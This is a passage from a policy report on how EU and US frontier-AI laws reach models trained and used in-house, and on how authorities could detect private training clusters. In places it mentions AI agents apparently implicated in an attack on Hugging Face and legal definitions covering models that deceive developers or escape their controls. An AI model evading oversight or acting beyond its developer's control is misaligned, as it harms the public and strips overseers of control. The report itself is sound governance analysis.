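The model comes within the Act as well. It affects applicants' rights, and the bank would find it hard to argue that the model is not essential to the loans. The bank therefore has to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and protect it against theft. The Commission can already enforce these duties, 16 months before the rules on credit decisions begin.

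Most banks would adapt an open-weight model instead of training one. Such a bank generally becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the limit set by the Commission. If the bank neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model.

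Suppose the bank used as much compute as Thomson Reuters, 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is far above the limit for an ordinary model, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but well below the limit for a model with systemic risk, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The bank could therefore become a provider by adapting the ordinary model but not by adapting the one with systemic risk. In either case, it would have to meet the high-risk rules for its credit system.

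### A laboratory that uses an unreleased model for research

Whether the Act exempts a laboratory's model depends on the research it is used for. If the laboratory trains a model solely to find out how hidden objectives arise, Article 2(6) probably exempts the model. If an AI company uses an unreleased model to design its next commercial model, the exemption does not apply because the research is product-oriented.

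That alone gives the company few duties, because although it puts a research system into service, AI research is not on the high-risk list. The company's duties for the model depend on Recital 97. The company can argue that its existing products run without the new model and that the research affects nobody's rights. The AI Office could reply that the company cannot provide its next product without the model that designed it. Pistillo's four steps would cover the model without settling this point, but only if a court gave little weight to the recital's exemption for internal processes.

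A company has a much weaker case for calling a model purely internal if a version from the same pre-training run is already on sale in the EU. A company that starts a new run only for research use has the best chance of avoiding the Act's duties for models, even though the resulting model may be its most capable. The company might also keep both the system and its users outside the EU.

### A firm outside the Union

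An American retailer trains a model at its headquarters, and its managers in France use the model's recommendations to choose staff for their shops. The retailer has not sold the model or installed it in Europe. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the output rule in Article 2(1)(c) brings the system within the Act. Slaughter and May explain that lawmakers included the rule partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and getting the results back. The recommendations also affect the rights of applicants in France, so under the Commission's test the retailer appears to have placed the model on the market.

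It is less clear whether the Act applies when an American company publishes a market report that it wrote with its own AI and a reader in Madrid downloads it. The Commission's guidelines on transparency exclude "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use". Slaughter and May complain that developers still don't know what they must do to rely on this exclusion, since a restriction in the terms of use may not be enough. The problem is smaller for an organisation that uses its own model, because it has more control over where outputs go than a seller of AI, whose customers can send them anywhere.

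If an American laboratory sends research results from an in-house model to its engineers in Dublin, the output rule applies again, but the system is not high-risk and the argument about the model is the same as for a European laboratory. The Commission would also find it harder to enforce any duties, because the laboratory's documents, staff and computers would be in the United States. The Dublin office would give the Commission someone to contact and assets from which to collect a fine, which it would not have if the laboratory sent the results only to an independent partner in the EU.

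## US laws that apply to training and internal use

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and a bill in Congress would set national rules. Under the California and New York laws and the federal bill, an organisation becomes a frontier developer by training a large enough model, whether or not it sells anything. These rules can therefore apply to a builder that owns its chips and keeps its model in-house. Its obligations under them depend largely on its finances.

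### What the states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in amended form on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds and much of the same wording.

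Both laws are about catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report that a developer owes when it deploys a new model never falls due for one it keeps to itself. But Kwon and Casper list separate duties on internal use for large frontier developers:

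- They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- They must review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company.
- They must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

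Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and state whether the incident involved internal use. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller developers, so one that conceals an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under it. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

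New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A company that sells AI nationwide will almost certainly have customers there. A self-builder has no customers, so it can stay outside the law by keeping its data centre and the staff who use the model in other states.

Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in 2026. It aims for transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and requires independent audits from 2028. California and New York instead rely on what developers tell them.

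### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would apply nationally. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and would cover models "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce, so use alone would be enough.

A developer counts as large if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Suppose a large developer never releases its model. Under the July text, it would still have to do the following:

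1. It files a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department, names its main owners and pays a fee. It renews the statement every year.
2. It publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This has to cover how it decides whether to use a model internally and how it protects the weights.
3. It sends the department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
4. It hires an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor gets access to records, staff and systems.
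5. It reports a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.

A very large developer would also need an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. An auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, while this assessor would judge whether the framework is good enough. The assessment would be continuous and explicitly cover internal use, and the government would receive a report at least every six months.

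The assessor judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. When a model is released as a product, the public gets many of the benefits. If a trading firm uses its own model, the profits may go entirely to the firm while outsiders bear much of the risk. The bill doesn't specify whether private profit counts as a benefit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
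|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from January 2027 | Bill |
| Money test for full duties | Over $500 million revenue a year | Over $500 million revenue a year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | None | None | Yearly audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers |
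| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

The bill sets a much lower fine for failing to register, $10,000 a day or $3.65 million a year. That is about 5% of the $73 million it would cost to rent the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a secretive builder might be willing to pay it.

A newcomer would also have 90 days after first qualifying as large before it had to register or publish a framework. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run like the one in the worked example, which takes 90 days, so it could finish its first frontier model before either duty began. New York requires registration before development starts, and the EU's notification deadline would also pass well before the run ended.

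Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released a section-by-section summary of the changes on 19 November, but the full text was not public ten days later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The disclosure and audит requirements would be important for self-built AI because this work happens inside the developer and needs no customer. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

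### What the incident rules would have meant for the Hugging Face attack

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August, assuming the research model had passed 10^26 FLOP and the attack counted as a critical safety incident.

It is doubtful that California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. The law counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack met several parts of that definition. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require death or injury, so the loss of control would have been enough,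 though the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

The bill also counts risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it covers accidents during testing, which a duty starting at internal deployment would miss. But even the 72-hour deadline would have expired a week after Hugging Face made the intrusion public. The 72 hours start only when the developer has understood what happened, so the deadline can't make up for poor monitoring.

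### Compute, revenue or spending

Training compute is the only one of the three triggers that concerns the model itself. A developer can calculate it before a run starts, regardless of who will use the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the bill counts compute from both the original training run and later substantial modifications. The text mentions reinforcement learning, and its wording seems broad enough to include the compute a model uses to generate the attempts it learns from.

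The wording is less clear about a company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further. If the original training took more than 10^26 FLOP, the combined total is above the threshold however little the company adds, so on a strict reading it becomes a frontier developer. The company could argue that it never trained anything with that much compute itself. The EU's one-third rule is crude, but it is clearer on this point.

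The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to take advances in algorithms and hardware into account. As training becomes more efficient, models as capable as today's largest will need less than 10^26 FLOP to train and so fall outside the law, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

Revenue is easy to verify, because companies already keep accounts and many have them audited. A revenue threshold also exempts firms that could not afford a compliance department. But it makes a law on developers depend on sales, which such a law was meant to avoid. Investors will finance a laboratory long before it has sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in September 2024 without a product.

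The Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, also set its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill's threshold of $50 million over three years is about a thirtieth of that per year. A well-funded laboratory might exceed it through interest alone, because $500 million in the bank at 4% would earn $60 million in three years. The bill doesn't define gross revenue, so the laboratory's lawyers could argue that interest is not included.

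Spending is a better sign of who is building frontier AI. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defends a spending test as a way to cover a handful of powerful companies and leave start-ups alone. But the builder decides which costs to attribute to AI. For example, a bank that runs both fraud detection and a language model on the same chips has some freedom in how it divides the cost of the chips between them.

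A high spending limit also misses efficient builders. The 14,000 B200s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP cost $420 million to $560 million. Even with servers, electricity and staff, a company that trained only one such model might spend less than $1 billion, and would spend far less than $5 billion.

The July bill applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposed framework, which would cover developers of very large models if either their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. It would cover Anthropic itself, as well as any competitor that spent heavily before it had customers.

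### Four builders under the different tests

The table shows how much the choice matters for four invented builders. "Full" means all the duties on internal use, and "basic" means reporting incidents and publishing a report if the builder ever releases the model. The last column shows a simple alternative without a revenue test: more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $5 billion in AI spending over 36 months.

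| Builder | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's framework | Compute and $5 billion spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $6 billion spent in 36 months | Basic | Basic | Full | Full |
| Trading firm: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $10 billion revenue a year, $900 million spent in 36 months | Full | Basic | None | None |
| Developer: 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion revenue a year, $6 billion spent in 36 months | None | None | None, if its compute threshold is 10^26 | None |
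| Public agency: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, funded by taxes, $6 billion spent in 36 months | Probably none | Probably none | Unclear | Unclear |

A revenue test excludes the laboratory, although the laboratory spends more than six times as much on AI as the trading firm and trains a larger model. It also never has to publish the public report, because it sells nothing. Its only remaining duty is to report incidents.

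The trading firm is the reverse case. The state laws cover it because they count revenue from any source, including trading profits. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, and the firm doesn't sell AI. Such a firm is plausible, since DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own use.

A developer could stay just under the threshold by ending the run in the worked example a day early, at about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning would count towards the total and could push it over the threshold. The developer could still have the finished model work longer on each task, because the laws don't count compute used after training.

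None of these laws fits public agencies well. Taxes are not revenue in the usual commercial sense, a state has little power over a federal agency, and the FRONTIER Act covers entities that operate in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

No single test covers all four builders, but lawmakers could set different triggers for different duties. Registration, incident reports and protection of the weights cost little compared with a frontier training run, so these duties could apply to everyone above the compute threshold. Lawmakers could then use a spending test to decide who has to pay for continuous outside assessment. This would cover the laboratory and the trading firm without imposing the most expensive duties on every newcomer.

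### Which of Kwon and Casper's gaps the new rules close

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the regulation of internal deployment: its scope is unclear, systems are assessed only once even though they keep changing, and regulators lack information.

American rules have become clearer about whether they cover internal use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal proposal of 2025, required developers to cooperate with government evaluations and backed this up with a ban on deployment. It defined deployment as giving someone outside the developer access, so the ban did not apply to a company that kept its model in-house. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover internal use directly, but neither defines the word "extensively", which both use to describe it. A company could test a model for months with a hundred researchers and claim that extensive use had not begun.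 The FRONTIER Act omits the word and covers how the developer decides whether to use the model internally at all.

The second gap is still mostly open. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and changes every day in February, through further training and new tools. By March it may be able to do much more, but each change looked too small to report. Under the state laws, the company defines which changes matter. It would eventually report the new risks in its quarterly summary, but it could complete a whole training run of 10^26 FLOP between two summaries.

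The FRONTIER Act would help in one way, by having an assessor continuously monitor each very large developer. For other developers, the drafting is weak because the bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, and "deploy" again means giving third parties access. Letting an in-house model start its own training runs may be the most consequential change a company makes all year, but it would not count as a substantial modification.

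Kwon and Casper found that a regulator must already know about a model before it can demand information about it. New York's register will identify large frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would create a national register, but California has none. The registers list companies rather than models, so they don't show what a developer has built.

Kwon and Casper also objected that states receive only summaries of test results and have no independent way to verify them. Illinois's audits should reduce this problem from 2028, and the federal bill would go further by providing access to systems and staff. But auditors can only visit companies that have hired them, so finding a training run that a builder hasn't disclosed would still require evidence from outside the company.

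### Voluntary access and the builder who declines

The federal government already sees some models before their release. Its testing centre, CAISI, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under voluntary agreements. An executive order of June 2026 also set up voluntary federal reviews of new models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

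These arrangements can start quickly, because nobody has to write regulations or license assessors first. Evaluators inside a laboratory can also see models that it never intends to release. But the laboratory sets the terms of their access, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, could not examine OpenAI's safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could impose security rules on its assessor only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets, and the assessor would have to tell the government about any significant limit on its access.

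Companies with products have reason to join the voluntary schemes, because they want customers and the government to trust them and may hope to avoid stricter laws. A trading firm that uses its own model gains little from showing it to a rival's former employee or a federal official. The firm can decline to join, though state laws still apply if it meets their thresholds, and it remains liable for harm. The Commerce Department could try sending a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic in June, but that letter restricted who had access to the models, not what Americans could do with them.

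According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would also let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt the release or use of a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Because the power covers use as well as release, it would apply to in-house models. But the department would need convincing evidence, and it would probably have none about a model kept secret.

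### Cost and secrecy

The technology industry's main complaint is the cost of complying with many different state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

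This estimate has little bearing on frontier laws. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and legislatures passed 131 of these in 2025. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP affects only organisations that can afford a very expensive training run, and the cost of an annual audit is unlikely to determine whether they build a model.

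Secrecy is a more serious objection for a self-builder. A software company advertises its models, but a trading firm may not want competitors to know that it has one. The FRONTIER Act would make public the names and frameworks of registered developers. An auditor with access to a company's systems could also leak or steal something valuable.

The bill would partly address this by letting developers black out trade secrets in published documents, as long as they explained why and gave the Commerce Department the full text. Developers could also make auditors work on the premises and forbid them to copy anything. A developer's name would still appear on the public list. Congress could keep the list confidential for organisations with no customers, and the regulator would still have the same information.

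### Federal law against state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The White House has also opposed individual state bills, including a frontier AI bill in Utah that it called "unfixable" in February 2026. That bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

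The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, while leaving them free to regulate its use. Readers disagreed about how it would affect the three existing frontier laws. The Washington Examiner wrote that they would survive, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override them all. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" them. The line between building and using AI is especially hard to draw for in-house models, because a company may use a model mainly to build the next one.

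The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that if Congress overrode state laws before federal rules were working, there would be a period with no working rules at either level. Congress can cancel state laws in a sentence, but methods for measuring loss of control and a profession of qualified assessors will take years to develop. The July bill had the same weakness. It would bar new state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but the duty to hire an assessor would not begin until a year after the government had licensed the first one able to take on a client.

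Under Trahan's November summary, the federal rules would become a minimum and stricter state laws would stand. This suits the governance of self-built AI better because a state could, for example, extend its rules to laboratories without revenue, and Congress could copy the idea if it worked. The industry would still face different rules in different states, which it wanted to avoid, but its position has weakened since the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections.

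### Whether the Constitution allows such laws

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force companies to speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could similarly argue that a requirement to publish a framework forces it to take a position on a controversial subject. A state can more easily defend a requirement to submit confidential summaries of internal risks, because they inform a regulator and don't make the developer speak publicly.

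States also face limits on regulating business beyond their borders. The Supreme Court read those limits fairly narrowly in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. But that law applied to sales in California. If a company in Texas trained and used a model only there, California would have no sale to regulate, so its claim to jurisdiction would be much weaker.

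Congress has a stronger legal basis for regulation, because its power over interstate commerce probably extends to a model that never leaves its owner's data centre. The Supreme Court rejected a similar limit on that power in 1942. In *Wickard v. Filburn*, a farmer had grown more wheat than federal law allowed and said that the extra was for use on his own farm. The Court upheld the penalty because farmers who grow their own wheat don't buy it on the market, and together they affect the national price. In 2005 it applied the same reasoning to home-grown marijuana. A company that trains its own model likewise doesn't buy that AI on the market, and it buys chips and electricity on a much larger scale than a farmer buys supplies.

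## Finding and checking training on privately owned hardware

The American laws on frontier developers apply once someone begins a large enough training run, but nobody can enforce them against a builder whose run they don't know about. An authority has to find the cluster and then check what it is being used to train. If the builder rented its chips, the cloud company could help with both. A builder that owns its chips still leaves traces with chip sellers, the electricity company and the planning office. Satellites can photograph its buildings, and its staff know what they are working on.

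How much these traces reveal depends mostly on the cluster's size. The cluster in the worked example, with 32,000 H100s and 45 megawatts of power, is fairly easy to find, but a building housing a cluster a hundred times smaller looks much like any other commercial building.

### Chip purchase records

Researchers can use public information to trace most advanced chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78%, to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, still enough for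 31 clusters like the worked example.

Purchase records can cover clusters of any size, because sellers count their chips. But they show who bought a chip, not where it is now or who uses it. Sales records alone therefore can't settle the allegations against Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, which depend on where its chips are and who uses them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked the company to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says his company has counted every chip it supplied, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating for more than a year.

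### Electricity and permits

A training cluster draws a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. The electricity company will therefore notice a 45-megawatt customer, but it may not know what the customer does. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low. Steelworks, paper mills, chip factories and bitcoin mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 bitcoin mines in the United States alone. An inspectorate could work through a list of customers this large. But at 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and millions of other customers with similar loads.

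Electricity use also gives a rough idea of how much training is possible. In the worked example, 97 gigawatt-hours are enough for 10^26 FLOP, or about 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour.

This estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Chen and colleagues measured utilisation from 35% to 85%, and over that range the same electricity would correspond to between 0.9 and 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, if power use stayed constant. The estimate also depends on the type of chip. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and a B200 as 1,000 watts. A B200 is 2.25 times as fast, so it performs about 1.6 times as many operations per watt.

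Even a perfect estimate would not show what the chips were used for. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but notes that no published study has measured how often it wrongly flags other computing as AI training.

Permits can identify a site before it uses any power. American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application may include the address, the owner and blueprints. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group finds and measures data centres, treats the generators' total capacity as a clue to the site's peak power demand. This clue is becoming less reliable, because some of the largest AI sites now install much less backup power than they use. Builders also change their plans, and many local governments don't publish permits online.

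### Malaysia's plan and the Texas grid

Malaysia's planned disclosure duty would let officials compare chip imports with power use. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, set out the plan on 12 November 2026. Operators would also have to report the locations of their data centres and name their largest customers. If a site had imported 32,000 H100s but drew only 5 megawatts months later, officials would have a good reason to visit. Tom's Hardware points out that chips can also go uninstalled for a long time, so only a physical count could show whether any were missing.

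The duty is not yet in force. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to present a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. The duty would cover only chips subject to American export controls, so operators would not have to declare Huawei processors. The ministry had no details yet about operators' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted in the article says that many operators provide only the building and the power, and may know little about who uses the machines.

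Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips since July 2025, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). The rule applies only when chips leave the country. In *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), Johari said of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary that he could not see which law would allow an investigation if a company buys chips for its own data centres. Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary within a week, but his remark largely holds for self-built AI in most countries. The disclosure duty would fill part of this gap.

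A government can also set conditions on a builder's access to electricity. In Texas, a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, sets rules for new users of 75 megawatts or more. They must tell the utility about similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state, and the grid operator can have them disconnected in an emergency. The law is meant to protect the grid and does not regulate what a data centre trains. It would not cover the worked example, which uses only 45 megawatts. But a state could use the same procedure to require a large AI site to register before it gets a connection.

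Withholding electricity would work even on a builder that made its own chips, because it would still need power. Some builders install their own gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid, though in the United States these need an air-quality permit. The main drawback is that a grid operator can refuse or cut off power only to a whole site, so stopping a bank's training run would also cut power to any payment systems on the same connection.

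### Satellite and thermal images

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside or on the roof. Epoch AI looks for this cooling equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and most factories lack. It then estimates the site's computing power as follows:

1. It counts the cooling units and measures their fans.
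2. It estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.
3. It converts the total into the power used by the computers.
4. It divides that by the power per chip, after working out from the owner's purchases which chips are probably inside.

At a building in Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI believes that its estimates of how many megawatts a site's computers use are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site with 45 megawatts of computers, the estimate would usually be between 32 and 63 megawatts. Epoch AI once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another.

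Small sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They attribute this to cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site typically has large cooling towers, which are rare on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

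The limit of 10 megawatts rests on this one small test, and intelligence agencies may do better. If the limit is roughly right, the training run in the worked example is easy to find today, but a later run that produces an equally good model might not be. At the efficiency gains discussed earlier, the power needed to train such a model in 90 days would fall below 10 megawatts after about 16 months at 3x a year, or 10 months at 6x.

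Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on large American sites, so the missing sites are not necessarily hidden. But it found many of those American sites with the help of public announcements and news reports, which a secretive builder would not provide.

Satellite images show buildings, but not who owns them or how they are used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with what their owners had announced, and finds discrepancies at both. It recommends satellite images as an independent check on companies' claims, but also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's 2024 objection that such images reveal little about the number or type of chips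 inside.

Thermal images can also show whether a site is running. The British company SatVu (2025) published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres and says it shows activity inside a large data centre in Texas almost as it happens. The data centre belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and its heat would look the same whether the chips were mining bitcoin or training AI.

### Staff and whistleblowers

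People inside the organisation can report things that outside measurements don't show, such as a model's purpose, its test results or a decision to ignore a warning. A large project also involves many outsiders who could report on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists data-centre operators, heating and cooling technicians and hardware vendors as possible sources, alongside AI researchers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the use of human sources as highly feasible and ready within a year.

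Whether employees come forward depends partly on the law. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess a developer's catastrophic risks when they report serious dangers to the authorities. Large frontier developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

The US Senate has gone further for chip smuggling by passing the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information (Mangalorean, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needs the House's approval. It covers only export violations, so an employee who reported an unregistered training run in Texas would not receive a reward.

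Human sources can report a cluster of any size, but smaller projects employ fewer people who could talk. The error rate of such reports is unknown. An employee may misunderstand a project or bear a grudge, and a lack of reports is very weak evidence that no training is taking place. A tip is most useful when an authority can compare it with power records or images.

| Signal | What it shows | Where it works best | Known errors |
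|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The buyer and the number of chips | Any size | About 22% of chips not linked to a particular company |
| Electricity use | A large, steady load | Above 10 MW | Rate of false alarms unknown |
| Permits | Address, owner, planned power | Large new sites | Plans change, and many permits are not online |
| Satellite images | Cooling, generators, construction | Above 10 MW | One program missed all four sites below 10 MW |
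| Thermal images | Whether a site is running | Large sites | Cannot tell AI from bitcoin mining |
| Staff | Purpose, tests, internal decisions | Any size, but better with many staff | Unknown |

These figures assume that the builder is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s with full confidence, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Most companies that build AI for themselves have no reason to hide. They want planning permission, insurance and a reliable grid connection, and many would register if the law clearly told them to.

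### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help to prove where it is because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The check works as follows:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in, and returns it.
3. The server confirms the signature, which shows that the answer came from that particular chip, and measures how long it took.
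4. The server converts the time into the greatest possible distance.

The formula is:

greatest distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip should be in Malaysia. China's island province of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A cautious checker might use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but the limit would still be 1,500 kilometres.

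Indirect cable routes and busy networks can delay a genuine reply, but it can't arrive sooner than the distance allows. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one only justifies another test. The method doesn't reveal which building the chip is in or anything about the work it is doing.

Ansari rates the software version as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no new research. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, which already have the necessary keys. One study cited by Ansari expects the system to need several dozen landmark servers and to cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest annual estimate would buy only about 310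 to 420 B200s at the prices Huang gave in 2024.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own scheme

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills meant for the annual defence bill, would require such a check, or a way to monitor inventories, for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to consent to the package, did so on 3 December. By mid-November, the White House had discussed the bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

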